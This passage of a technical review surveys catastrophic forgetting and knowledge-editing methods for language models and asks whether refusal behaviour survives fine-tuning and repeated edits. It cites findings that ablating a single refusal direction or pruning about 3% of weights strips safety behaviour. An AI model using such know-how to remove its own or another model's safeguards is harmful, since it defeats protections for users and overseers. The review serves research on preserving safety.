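In *Unforgotten Safety* (December 2025), Alssum and colleagues used less replay and only one new task at a time. They first trained Llama2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half harmful requests and half harmless ones. They then trained it on arithmetic, film reviews or code, adding safety examples equal to 5% of the task data. For replay, they distilled from the model as it was after safety training.

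The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with after each task. Learning without Forgetting needs no old examples. It keeps the model's internal vectors for the new task's inputs close to their earlier values, so the new data also serve as rehearsal inputs.

| Method | Arithmetic | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| Distillation on safety examples | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
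| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

Distillation worked much better here than it did for Mistral in the three-task experiments, probably because Alssum and colleagues had just trained their model to refuse, so there was good behavior to preserve. Their replay examples also resembled the data used for that refusal training, which developers who edit someone else's model seldom have.

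Protection modestly reduced arithmetic accuracy, from 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning to 22.0% with distillation on safety examples and 20.4% with Learning without Forgetting.

Alssum and colleagues then replaced some of the arithmetic examples with harmful requests and compliant answers. With 10% harmful data, both methods kept compliance below 3%. With 20%, compliance rose to 55.6% under Learning without Forgetting. With distillation on safety examples, it was only 3.5% at that level and 4.8% with 30% harmful data. When new material directly contradicts the old behavior, rehearsal on separate examples seems much safer than relying on the new inputs. With 10% harmful data, reducing the safety examples from 250 to 50, or 1% of the task data, raised compliance only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

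In the same setting, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests after distillation, compared with 3.0% after Learning without Forgetting and 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's rate is low partly because it complied with almost everything.

### Learning from the model's own outputs

Pseudorehearsal uses a network's own outputs to preserve old behavior, and a model can also learn something new from its own outputs. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training reinforces the correct ones. These answers are on-policy data, meaning the current version of the model generates them.

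Researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights on one task and measured the average drop in score on others, including two safety datasets. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on answers from a larger model, it gained 25.2 percentage points in instruction following and lost an average of 27.8 on the other tasks. With reinforcement learning, it gained 18.4 points and lost 3.4. On a number puzzle, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by 25.5 points and lowered the average on other tasks by 36.4, while reinforcement learning raised the score by 60.4 and did not lower the average.

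Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data are the main reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving far from the original model, but in most cases they found about the same trade-off between learning and forgetting without it. A simpler reinforcement learning method also caused little forgetting, although the models learned less.

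When a model trains on its own correct answers, those answers have to be kept current. A model still forgot severely when it trained on answers it had written before training began. Qwen models that wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data forgot little or nothing, and they learned about as much as in ordinary fine-tuning. Replay data don't necessarily need to be refreshed in this way, because they are meant to record how the original model behaved, and new outputs from a model that has started to drift would reflect its changed behavior.

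On-policy learning is difficult to apply to knowledge edits. A model that places the Space Needle in Seattle will almost never write "Paris" on its own, so there are almost no correct answers to reinforce. Putting the new fact in the prompt would let the model write about it, but that text would still be improbable without the prompt. SEAL trains on text that the model generates from a passage in its prompt, and its model still gradually forgot earlier passages.

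### Replay in a large model

The largest model in these replay studies is Jupiter-N, which has 120 billion weights. Drayson (2026, *Jupiter-N Technical Report*) built it from Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Super, using LoRA training to teach it Welsh, British customs and how to use a computer terminal. About 22% of the training examples were replay, made up of chat replies and step-by-step reasoning from the original model and part of the instruction-following data from its earlier training.

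After training, Jupiter-N scored 94.0% on school arithmetic, compared with 93.6% for the original model. On AgentHarm, a test with 110 malicious tasks, the rate of harmful completions fell from 78.6% to 73.4% without step-by-step reasoning and from 55.4% to 53.8% with it. The second difference is about two tasks. These results do not prove that replay preserved the abilities, because Drayson did not train a version of the large model without replay.

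Drayson compared training mixtures with and without replies by the original model, using a related model with 4 billion weights. The model's instruction-following score fell from 88.7% to 86.1% without the replies, but only to 88.2% with them. Its arithmetic score fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without the replies and to 81.1% with them, so including them did not restore arithmetic. Drayson changed other training settings between the runs, so the recovery in instruction following is only suggestive evidence that the replies helped.

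### What has been tried on edits

Rehearsal on encyclopedia text is standard in editing, since ROME and MEMIT both use *C*₀. Liu and colleagues also tested rehearsing earlier edits, with good results for the edits themselves. For conversations and refusals, the case for rehearsal is an extrapolation from fine-tuning, supported by the formula for *C*₀.

The *CrispEdit* tests show that the content of the rehearsal matters. The model trained on all the facts together rehearsed every edit throughout training, yet it became much worse at following instructions. The decline was even larger when the facts arrived in sequence, so rehearsing all the facts may have helped somewhat, but it did not replace rehearsing instructions.

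Editors that train with gradient descent, such as LoRA, could adopt safety replay almost unchanged. Sweep rehearsal, which draws a few examples afresh at every training step, would suit them. If each edit takes 20 steps and each step includes three replay examples from a pool of 500, the model would train on each example about 120 times over 1,000 edits. Supervised replay on that scale could make the model refuse far too often, so distillation from the original model seems better if that model already behaves as required. The distillation set should exclude prompts about edited facts, or replay would work against the edits.

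For ROME and MEMIT, a direct test would apply the same 1,000 edits with three versions of *C*₀, all with the same total weight. One would use only Wikipedia text, another would replace half of it with conversations that include refusals, and a control would replace half with other text, such as computer code. If rehearsal works as the formula implies, the model edited with conversations in *C*₀ should keep more of its refusals than the other two, but its answers about neighboring facts should degrade somewhat more than those of the model edited with only Wikipedia text.

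## Do orthogonal updates and weight constraints carry over?

Some remedies restrict weight changes instead of using rehearsal, so that a new item has little effect on old ones. Psychologists tried this on small networks from 1990 onward, and many model editors designed for long sequences of edits now depend on it.

### Remedies from the small networks

Chris Kortge worked with networks that learn to reproduce their input. Such a network copies the familiar parts of a new pattern well and the unfamiliar parts badly. Kortge subtracted the network's output from the pattern and called the difference the novelty vector. Connections from input units with large novelty values then changed the most.

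In a linear network, this rule can protect old patterns completely. If the network starts with all its weights at zero and learns the old patterns perfectly with the delta rule, it reproduces any mixture of them and returns zero for any pattern at right angles to all of them. The novelty vector is therefore the part of a new pattern that is at right angles to every old pattern. A weight change that uses only this part leaves every old output unchanged.

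French's activation sharpening (1991) makes the hidden patterns more distinct. After each input, the procedure moves the most active hidden unit a little closer to 1 and the others closer to 0, then adjusts the connections into the hidden layer to produce this sharper pattern. With a sharpening factor of 0.2, (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.16, 0.08, 0.92, 0.08). After many repetitions, each item relies on only a few units, and items that rely on different units hardly interfere. Sharpening significantly reduced forgetting as long as the network didn't have too many patterns to learn. If every item needs its own unit, a layer of eight units can hold only eight items.

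Networks that used sparse codes of this kind generalized less well to new examples and were worse at distinguishing patterns, although Lewandowsky's simulations suggest that some ways of reducing overlap avoid these problems.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced a third remedy, elastic weight consolidation, in 2017 for larger networks that learn several tasks in sequence. After each task, it estimates how much the network's answers depend on each weight. It then adds a penalty to later training:

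(λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

Here θᵢ\* is a weight's value after the old task, *F*ᵢ is its estimated importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The more important a weight is, the harder the penalty makes it to change.

For a single linear layer, this penalty amounts to a simplified *C*₀. The full *C*₀ also records which entries of the old keys tend to be active together, while elastic weight consolidation treats each weight separately. Suppose the only old key is (0.71, 0.71) and an edit has the key (1, 0). The old key's entries are equally large, so the penalty treats both weights alike. The editor then changes only the first weight, which shifts the old key's output by 71% of the residual. An editor using the full *C*₀ can raise the first weight and lower the second by the same amount, which stores the edit without changing the old output. Protecting directions suits editing better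 than protecting individual weights because facts share weights and differ mainly in the direction of their keys.

Activation sharpening has no close counterpart in ROME or MEMIT, which take the keys as they are. Novelty vectors do have one.

### Projecting an edit away from old keys

AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025) applies the same idea to the layers that MEMIT edits. It splits *C*₀ into orthogonal directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how large the sampled keys' components are along it. Directions with an eigenvalue of zero form the null space. The projection matrix *P* keeps the part of a vector that lies in the null space and removes the rest, so *Pj* = 0 for every sampled key *j*. AlphaEdit allows only weight changes of the form Δ*P*. Since Δ*Pj* = 0, the layer's output for *j* stays the same however large the change is.

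Within this restriction, AlphaEdit minimizes

‖(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₁ − *V*₁‖² + ‖Δ*PK*ₚ‖² + λ‖Δ*P*‖²

The first term fits the new keys *K*₁ to their new values *V*₁, the second discourages changes at the keys *K*ₚ of earlier edits, and the third limits the overall size of the change. Setting the derivative to zero, and using the fact that projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, gives

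Δ*P* = *RK*₁ᵀ*P* (*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ*P* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ*P* + λ*I*)⁻¹

where *R* again holds the residuals. This agrees with the formula in Suresh and Hariharan (2026), *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. For one edit with no predecessors and a negligible λ, it reduces to *r*(*Pk*)ᵀ/(*k*ᵀ*Pk*), which is ROME's formula with *P* in place of *C*₀⁻¹.

A three-dimensional example shows the benefit and the drawback of the projection. Suppose the sampled old keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the edit's key is (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). The old keys don't use the third direction, so the projection keeps only (0, 0, 0.64). The table compares this with the plain update, which weights all directions equally. The first four rows give the share of the residual that reaches each key.

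| | Plain update | Projected update |
|---|---|---|
| Old key (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0 |
| Old key (0, 1, 0) | 0.48 | 0 |
| Paraphrase of the edit, (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Old key missing from the sample, (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Size of the weight change, relative to the residual | 1 | 1.56 |

The edit now leaves the outputs for both sampled keys unchanged. But it must produce its full effect through the remaining 0.64 of its own key, so the weight change must be 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as large. For an old key that the sample missed, the output can therefore change more than it would have without the projection.

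The paraphrase also receives less of the edit, which looks like the familiar drawback of sparse codes. But in practice, AlphaEdit's edits don't seem to carry over to paraphrases any less well than MEMIT's. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) found in *BetaEdit* that after 300 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 71.5% of paraphrased prompts produced the new answer with AlphaEdit and 61.0% with MEMIT. The comparison in the table exaggerates the drawback because its baseline is the plain update, whereas MEMIT's *C*₀ already steers edits away from heavily used directions.

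### Why the null space leaks

In a real model, the sampled keys have at least a small component in every direction, so no eigenvalue is exactly zero and the true null space contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues below a threshold, such as 0.02, as zero.

Suppose the three-dimensional memory also holds a short old key, (0, 0, 0.1). This key gives the third direction an eigenvalue of 0.01, which is below the threshold, so AlphaEdit still treats that direction as free. The edit then sends 15.6% of its residual to the short key. ROME's formula, using the full *C*₀, would send 15.4% there and just over 1% to each of the other two old keys, so the projection gains very little here. It can even do worse than ROME's formula when many directions are weakly used, because the projector treats them all alike, while *C*₀ still steers the edit toward the least used.

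Liu and colleagues measured this leakage as the total change in the layer's outputs for the sampled keys. Across 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the leakage grew steadily under AlphaEdit and was often larger than under MEMIT. Their method, BetaEdit, restores MEMIT's preservation term inside the projected update. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the set that defines the projector, and recalculates the projector every 1,000 edits.

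The table shows the percentage of CounterFact edits that worked when the researchers applied them one at a time. All three editors, including this version of MEMIT, accounted for the keys of earlier edits.

| Model and editor | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 |
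| GPT-J, MEMIT | 97.8 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
| GPT-J, BetaEdit | 98.8 | 96.6 | 86.0 |

After 10,000 edits with BetaEdit, Llama-3's MMLU score was 57.4, compared with about 60 after 300 edits. Locality, the share of unrelated facts that the model got right, fell more, from 21.8% before editing to 10.2%.

Removing either of BetaEdit's additions caused Llama-3 to collapse within 5,000 edits. MEMIT's failure at 10,000 edits may depend on the model and the implementation. The editor in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* also tracks earlier keys, and it still worked after 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B.

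Another of their experiments supports key overlap as the cause. The researchers attached each fact to the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", instead of the last token of its subject. Even with protection for earlier edits, only 54.7% of 300 edits to Llama-3 worked, compared with 96.8% when facts were attached to the subject's last token. After 2,000 edits, the model was useless. Projection can keep new edits from interfering with old ones only if their keys differ, so several edits about the same subject could cause the same problem.

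### Can others reproduce AlphaEdit's results?

Suresh and Hariharan ran AlphaEdit's published code with 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. They closely matched the original efficacy scores and also tested newer models. As in earlier tests with CounterFact, these scores only compare the probabilities of two answers.

| Model | Efficacy, original study | Efficacy, reproduction | Neighborhood score before edits | Neighborhood score after edits |
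|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 98.90 | 99.25 | 89.48 | 68.96 |
| GPT2-XL | 99.50 | 99.50 | 78.05 | 66.05 |
| GPT-J | 99.75 | 99.80 | 83.41 | 75.70 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | – | 99.80 | 84.01 | 79.97 |

Suresh and Hariharan couldn't reproduce the quality of the edited models' writing. Edited Llama3-8B scored 3.44 on how closely its text matches reference text about the new answer, whereas the original study reported 32.40. They found a likely fault in how the code generates text from prompts of different lengths. Correcting it brought the unedited model's score closer to the published one, but the edited model's text remained incoherent. They could not determine whether the edits or another fault in the code caused this.

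AlphaEdit scored poorly on two other models. On Gemma-2-2B, efficacy reached only 45.25%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a normalization step after the feed-forward network, which rescales whatever the edit adds. Phi-3 scored 48.85%, but it had scored 46.35% before editing, when a working model should have strongly preferred the true answers. The Phi-3 test was probably faulty, so its result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit.

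After 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48% and 49% in all four models they tested at this length, about what noise would produce. GPT-J then scored 97.83% after 10,000 edits. Another 5,000 edits are unlikely to have repaired a ruined model, and GPT-J did not collapse on their general language tasks either. In the BetaEdit tests, AlphaEdit still had 95.9% efficacy on GPT-J after 5,000 edits. GPT-J's dip is therefore more likely an error than a real collapse. Llama-3's decline is more credible because other teams found it too. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) also saw this model's retention of knowledge begin to fall significantly after about 5,000 zsRE edits with existing methods.

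### Weights that keep growing

Projection requires larger weight changes, and large weights can make later changes larger still. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, worked out this feedback for the case in which an editor weights all directions equally. An edit replaces the layer's output for one key and leaves its output for anything at right angles to that key unchanged. The squared norm of the weights therefore changes by

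(‖new value‖² − ‖old output‖²) / ‖key‖²

For example, replacing an output of length 3 with a value of length 5, under a key of length 1, adds 25 − 9 = 16 to the squared norm. Both lengths increase as the weights grow, but the length of the new values increases faster. Each edit therefore increases the squared norm by a roughly constant percentage, which is exponential growth. MEMIT's weights closely followed an exponential curve in both Llama-3 and GPT-J.

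Norm anchoring breaks the loop by rescaling every new value to a fixed length without changing its direction. The editor chooses that length by making trial edits on the original model and measuring the typical length of a new value. Limiting the size of each weight change doesn't have the same effect, because the target values can still grow.

On Llama3-8B with CounterFact, anchoring delayed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500. AlphaEdit collapsed after about 4,000 edits without anchoring, but with it did not collapse after all 20,877 edits, applied one at a time. At the end of that run, efficacy was 97.95%, the paraphrase score was 82.71%, and the neighborhood score had dropped from 89.79% to 60.44%. The benefit was smaller on Qwen2.5-7B, where anchoring raised AlphaEdit's efficacy from 84.59% to 90.44% but slightly lowered its paraphrase score.

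Anchoring didn't make single edits noticeably weaker. But norm growth can't be the only cause of collapse, because MEMIT still failed after 1,500 edits with its values anchored. AlphaEdit also protects old keys and earlier edits, and it seems to need both kinds of protection to keep working over many edits.

*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) goes further and keeps the norm exactly constant. Its method, MOSE, multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. This also preserves the condition number, which measures how unevenly a matrix stretches different inputs. MOSE uses the orthogonal matrix that best moves the outputs for the edited keys to their new values while keeping the outputs for sampled keys in place. Xu and colleagues report a 12.08% improvement in sequential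 editing over earlier methods, while retaining 95.73% of general abilities.

A constant norm does not guarantee that knowledge is preserved, though. A random rotation would also keep the norm and condition number constant, yet it would scramble every fact in the layer. MOSE also interferes with facts differently from AlphaEdit, because its rotation acts on the layer's outputs. It therefore moves two facts together if their values are similar, even if their keys are orthogonal.

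UltraEdit controls scale differently, through lifelong normalization. It keeps running statistics of the internal vectors and training gradients from all edits so far, and uses them to center and rescale each new edit's vectors and gradients before calculating the weight change. Centering removes whatever the edits have in common, which would otherwise push old facts in the same direction with every edit. This may be why UltraEdit can keep a model working through very long sequences, but not all of the edits work. In the norm-anchoring tests on Llama3-8B, UltraEdit had 77.61% efficacy after 19,086 zsRE edits but only 60.06% after the full CounterFact run. Its CounterFact neighborhood score was 43.88%, below what noise would produce.

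### Shielding the strongest directions

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVIVE, which uses the weights themselves to determine what to protect, whereas AlphaEdit uses sampled text. Any matrix can be written as a sum of parts, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction, scaled by a number called the singular value. The parts with the largest singular values are called dominant.

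Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the feed-forward matrices of LLaMA3-8B from only the dominant singular components that account for 5% of the sum of the singular values. The model kept about 62.6% of its performance on general language tasks. Random changes to the dominant input directions did much more harm than changes of the same size elsewhere. The researchers then applied 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. The model's abilities declined rapidly after round 10, and by round 20 its dominant directions were almost at right angles to the original ones.

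They conclude that damage to these directions is a main cause of collapse. The timing only partly supports this. The overall measure of similarity to the original dominant parts fell sharply only after about round 15, when the model's abilities were already well into decline, although the individual directions had been rotating gradually before that.

REVIVE filters the weight changes that other editors make. It expresses each change in terms of the original matrix's input and output directions and removes every component that involves a dominant direction on either side. The researchers applied 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B in batches of 100. Without the filter, MEMIT and RECT (an editor that discards small weight changes) had reduced the model's general abilities to nearly zero by 3,000 edits, and AlphaEdit ruined them after 8,000. With the filter, the edited models kept an average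 of 86.34% of their original performance after all 10,000 edits. MEMIT's efficacy was 95.62%, although the neighborhood score fell from 89.73% to 62.17%.

The filter also limited norm growth. In one layer of GPT-J, the norm grew from 105.5 to 20,947 over 10,000 edits with MEMIT alone, but only to 163.5 with REVIVE. This makes the two explanations harder to separate, because REVIVE may help by protecting the dominant directions, by keeping the weights small, or both.

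### How many directions are free?

In the three-dimensional example, the first edit uses the only free direction, so protecting that edit leaves none for a second. After each batch of edits, the editor in *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) protects the directions that batch used by removing them from the projector, so later edits can't use them. AlphaEdit keeps the same projector throughout and only discourages interference with earlier edits. As edits accumulate, the trade-off between storing new facts and preserving edited ones gets worse.

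Exact protection therefore has a hard limit. A layer can't have more independent keys than a key has entries, which is 14,336 in Llama-3-8B, 16,384 in GPT-J and 18,944 in Qwen2.5-7B. The norm-anchoring run made 20,877 edits to each of these models, so the edits could not all have had their own directions, even if ordinary text used none. The long runs relied on superposition, and they show that a model can tolerate the slight interference that superposition causes.

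Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues for a far lower limit. According to this doctoral thesis, in-weight editing of Llama-2 7B can remain both local and general for only about 13 edits, after which the model needs retraining. The argument has several premises. The edits must change the model's own weights, carry over to paraphrases, and keep the disturbance to other facts within a tolerance τ. The model must also store its facts in superposition. The capacity is then approximately

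*K*\* ≈ τ√*d* / (*c*η(1 − 1/α))

where *d* is the dimension of the model's representations and Guo sets the other constants using Llama-2's superposition parameters. Guo cites ROME's decline at about 15 edits and MEMIT's at about 25 as support.

The factor √*d* suggests that the bound describes a bad case. Two random directions in *d* dimensions overlap by about 1/√*d*, so disturbances that all have the same sign reach a tolerance of τ after roughly τ√*d* edits. If their signs vary, as in the overlaps that Hu and colleagues measured, the square-root rule applies and the limit rises from 13 edits to 169.

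Guo acknowledges that some editors last much longer, but replies that each drops a premise of the argument. For example, one stores its facts in an external memory, and another edits separate concepts that aren't in superposition. The long runs with BetaEdit, REVIVE and norm anchoring do change the model's own weights, but their locality fell substantially, so they don't contradict a claim about edits that stay local.

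AlphaEdit's results on Qwen2.5-3B are harder to reconcile with the claim. After 2,000 edits, about 150 times as many as Guo allows for Llama-2, the model preferred the new answer for 99.80% of the edited prompts and 88.78% of paraphrases, and its neighborhood score was only 4 points lower than before. A stricter test of locality might reveal more damage, and the constants for this model could differ. Still, a conflict between locality and generalization need not be severe at 13 edits, which is a reason not to treat Guo's figure as a general limit.

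### Could safety data define the protected directions?

None of these editors computes its protected directions from refusals or other safety data. An editor could add keys from this data to the sample used to compute *C*₀, but AlphaEdit's threshold can still leave safety directions unprotected, a problem that MEMIT doesn't have. Suppose refusals supply 1% of the sampled keys and use a direction that no other keys use, with an average squared activation of 1. Averaged over the whole sample, the eigenvalue is 0.01, which is below AlphaEdit's threshold of 0.02, so the editor would treat the direction as free to change. To protect it, a developer would have to give the safety keys more weight or compute a separate projector for them.

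Protecting more directions also leaves less of each edit's key. If 0.64 of a key's length remains after ordinary text is protected and 0.4 remains after safety data is added, the required weight change grows from 1.56 to 2.5 times the residual. Protecting safety data therefore adds little to the weight change only if safety behavior uses a few directions of its own.

Studies give mixed answers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that a single direction largely controlled refusals in each of 13 chat models. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues found that removing about 3% of a model's weights could destroy its safety while leaving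 most of its usefulness intact. But freezing the safety-critical weights did not protect the model against harmful fine-tuning. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues found that the directions that strengthened safe behavior also strengthened useful behavior, and that harmful and harmless prompts activated overlapping representations.

These findings are compatible because a single direction can carry the decision to refuse even if the model recognizes harmful requests through features that it also uses for everything else. An editor could easily keep its edits from writing along the refusal direction, since this constrains only one dimension of the layer's output. It would be much harder to protect all the keys that help the model recognize a harmful request. Preserving the refusal direction may not be enough, since Ruellan and Benavides-Prado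 found that how well Mistral preserved it was a poor predictor of whether the model still refused.

Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, combine projection with behavioral training. Their editor, GLIME, keeps each update orthogonal to directions that earlier edits used and rehearses a few of those edits. It also uses preference training on pairs of better and worse replies from a general alignment dataset. After a long series of edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct from MQuAKE, a dataset for multi-step questions, 83.0% of GLIME's edits worked when the model wrote its own answers, compared with 60.4% of AlphaEdit's. The protected directions come from earlier edits, so any protection for refusals would have to come from the preference training.

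Suresh and Hariharan came closest to directly testing refusals under projection. They gave models edited with AlphaEdit the full XSTest, which includes both harmless requests and requests that a model should refuse. Llama3-8B had the best score of the four models and kept it until about 5,000 edits, then fell to the level of the others, including GPT-J and GPT2-XL, which had no refusal training. Its score on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, dropped sharply at about the same point. Refusals therefore seem to have failed at about the same time as the model's other abilities. But the test combines both kinds of request in one score, so it can't show whether the model had started to comply with harmful requests or to refuse harmless ones.

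## Do separate memories and consolidation carry over?

Rehearsal and projection both store new facts in the same weights as the old ones. Another remedy, drawn from research on amnesia, puts new facts in a separate memory and moves them into the main one slowly, or not at all.

### Why the brain may need two memories

Damage to the hippocampus and nearby brain regions can leave people unable to learn new facts or remember new events, although they can still learn skills such as reading mirror-reversed print. They also lose memories from before the damage, in severe cases going back 15 years or more, but keep their oldest memories.

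McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, explain this pattern with two learning systems. The hippocampus stores an experience quickly, in a sparse pattern that overlaps little with the patterns for similar experiences. Each time it reinstates that pattern, during recall or sleep, the connections in the neocortex, which holds general knowledge and skills, change slightly. This gradual transfer is called consolidation, and after enough repetitions the memory no longer depends on the hippocampus.

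In two experiments, rats that lost their hippocampus within a day of learning performed at chance, while rats that lost it later remembered much more. The memory outside the hippocampus must have grown stronger in the meantime. This result doesn't fit the simpler explanation that the brain stores two copies from the start and the one in the hippocampus fades faster, because then waiting longer before losing the hippocampus would never improve memory.

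On this account, the neocortex learns slowly because it has to find the structure that many experiences share, which requires small steps and interleaving new items with old ones. Small steps alone are not enough. In *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, French (1997) trained a small network on twelve patterns and then on two that conflicted with them. At every learning rate he tried, down to 0.0001, the network never reproduced more than one of the original twelve correctly. French presents this as a problem for McClelland's theory, but the theory also calls for interleaving. The harder problem is finding a source of old items once the originals are gone.

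### Fast and slow weights

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) put both kinds of memory into one network. Each connection has a slow weight for lasting knowledge and a fast weight that learns quickly and shrinks by 1% after every update. The network uses their sum. Half of any change to a fast weight is gone after 69 updates, so the fast weights act as a temporary overlay on the slow weights.

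Hinton and Plaut trained such a network on 100 random associations and then on five new ones, and learning the new ones damaged the old ones. When they retrained it on only ten of the original 100, the other 90 at first improved almost as much as the ten. Learning the new items had shifted the weights in a more or less random direction, and practicing a few old items moved the weights part of the way back. The effect requires overlapping inputs, so it would be small in a large network whose inputs averaged zero, because random inputs would then be nearly at right angles to each other.

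Zheng and colleagues found something similar in a language model, where retraining on half of the old questions restored the answers to the rest. In Hinton and Plaut's network, though, the repair is stored in the fast weights, so the new associations return when those weights decay. The closest counterpart in a language model is a set of LoRA weights that a developer can attach and remove.

### Two networks that share what they know

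French's own solution divides the network into an early-processing area for new items and a final-storage area for old ones. The early-processing area trains on each new item together with pseudopatterns (Robins's pseudoitems) that the final-storage area generates. The early-processing area's weights then replace those in final storage. French tested this on the voting records of 20 members of Congress, which the network learned one at a time. An ordinary network ended up recalling about 40% of the records exactly. The divided network recalled 65% with five pseudopatterns per new item and 85% with 50.

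Ans and Rousset (2000), in *Neural networks with a self-refreshing memory*, passed pseudopatterns in both directions between two networks. To improve the patterns, they sent random input around a loop inside the generating network five times before using the result. One network learned 916 sums in decimal notation and passed that knowledge to its partner. It then learned 229 sums in base 8, alternating each with one pseudopattern from the partner. Its recall of the decimal sums dipped and then returned to 100%.

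In another test, they filtered out every pseudopattern that resembled any of 20 random associations the first network had learned. Only 12.7% of the pseudopatterns remained, yet the partner network learned all 20 associations perfectly from them. Knowledge can therefore pass from one network to another without the original items, at least when the networks are this small.

Neither design moves new items slowly into a stable store. French's design replaces all of final storage after every item, so the second area is a saved copy that supplies rehearsal material. Language model developers can already do the equivalent by distilling from a saved copy of the original model.

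### Edits outside the main weights

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers built several model editors that resemble the hippocampus in the theory. These editors store each edit apart from the model's original weights, so they need a rule for when to use it.

| Editor | Where it stores an edit | When it uses the edit |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC (2022) | As text in a cache | A classifier judges that the prompt falls under a stored edit, and a second, usually smaller model then answers |
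| GRACE (2023) | As a key and a value in a codebook attached to one layer | The layer's current vector lies within a set distance of the key |
| WISE (2024) | In an edited copy of one feed-forward matrix | The copy and the original respond to the prompt differently enough |
| Larimar (2024) | In a memory matrix outside the language model | A detector finds that the prompt resembles something in the memory |

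GRACE comes closest to the sparse storage of the hippocampus, because each edit has its own entry. WISE writes many edits into the same copied matrix, where they can still interfere with one another. To limit this, it trains groups of edits on different random subsets of the weights and then merges the results. Larimar writes to its memory without training any weights, which *EVAF* (2026) contrasts with a method that writes into the model itself.

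These editors can fail in a new way, by misjudging whether an edit applies to a prompt. If the rule is too strict, a reworded question gets the old answer, and if it is too loose, the edit changes answers to unrelated questions. GRACE controls this tradeoff with a radius around each edit's key. A wider radius around the Space Needle's key covers more paraphrases, but also more questions about other buildings.

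In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GRACE and WISE after 1,000 sequential zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the model writing its own answers. GRACE's edits again almost never took effect. The model gave the new answer 5.5% of the time, compared with 2.8% before editing. With WISE, it gave the new answer 4.3% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 38.6% to 2.2%. WISE seems to have used its side memory for unrelated questions, although the scores don't show which memory produced each answer. On CounterFact, WISE left answers to unrelated questions nearly intact, so a threshold for using the side memory may work on one dataset but fail on another.

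Unrelated prompts can also trigger stored edits more often as edits accumulate, even though the main weights never change. Suppose each stored edit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being triggered by an unrelated prompt, independently of the others. With 1,000 edits, 9.5% of unrelated prompts would trigger at least one of them, and with 5,000 edits, 39% would. In practice, the errors would cluster on prompts about edited subjects.

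### Editing a built-in memory

Some language models now have a built-in separate memory. In DeepSeek's Engram design, the model looks up a stored vector, or embedding, for each short run of tokens (an n-gram) in its input and feeds these vectors into its main network. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use memories of this kind. When researchers switched off Engram's memory, the model lost much of its factual knowledge but could still reason about information in the prompt.

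Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, edit only these embeddings. Their method first has the model write several wordings of the fact and searches for one change to the memory's output that produces the new answer for all of them. It then divides that change among the embeddings that the wordings activate:

*U* = (*A*ᵀ*A* + Λ)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*B*

Each row of *A* marks which n-grams one wording activates, the matching row of *B* holds the change needed for that wording, and *U* contains the resulting updates. Λ holds a penalty for each embedding. The penalty is larger for short or common n-grams because many other texts use them. This is the same kind of best fit as MEMIT's, with Λ in place of *C*₀.

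A small example shows why the paraphrases matter. Suppose the prompt activates two phrases: "Space Needle", with a penalty of 1, and the rarer "the Space Needle", with a penalty of 0.1. The rarer phrase then gets 83% of the change and "Space Needle" gets 8%. A new wording such as "Seattle's Space Needle" activates only "Space Needle", so it would get just 8% of the edit. If the editor uses ten wordings that each have their own longer phrase, "Space Needle" gets 48%, and so does any new wording. The same 48% also affects every other text that mentions the Space Needle.

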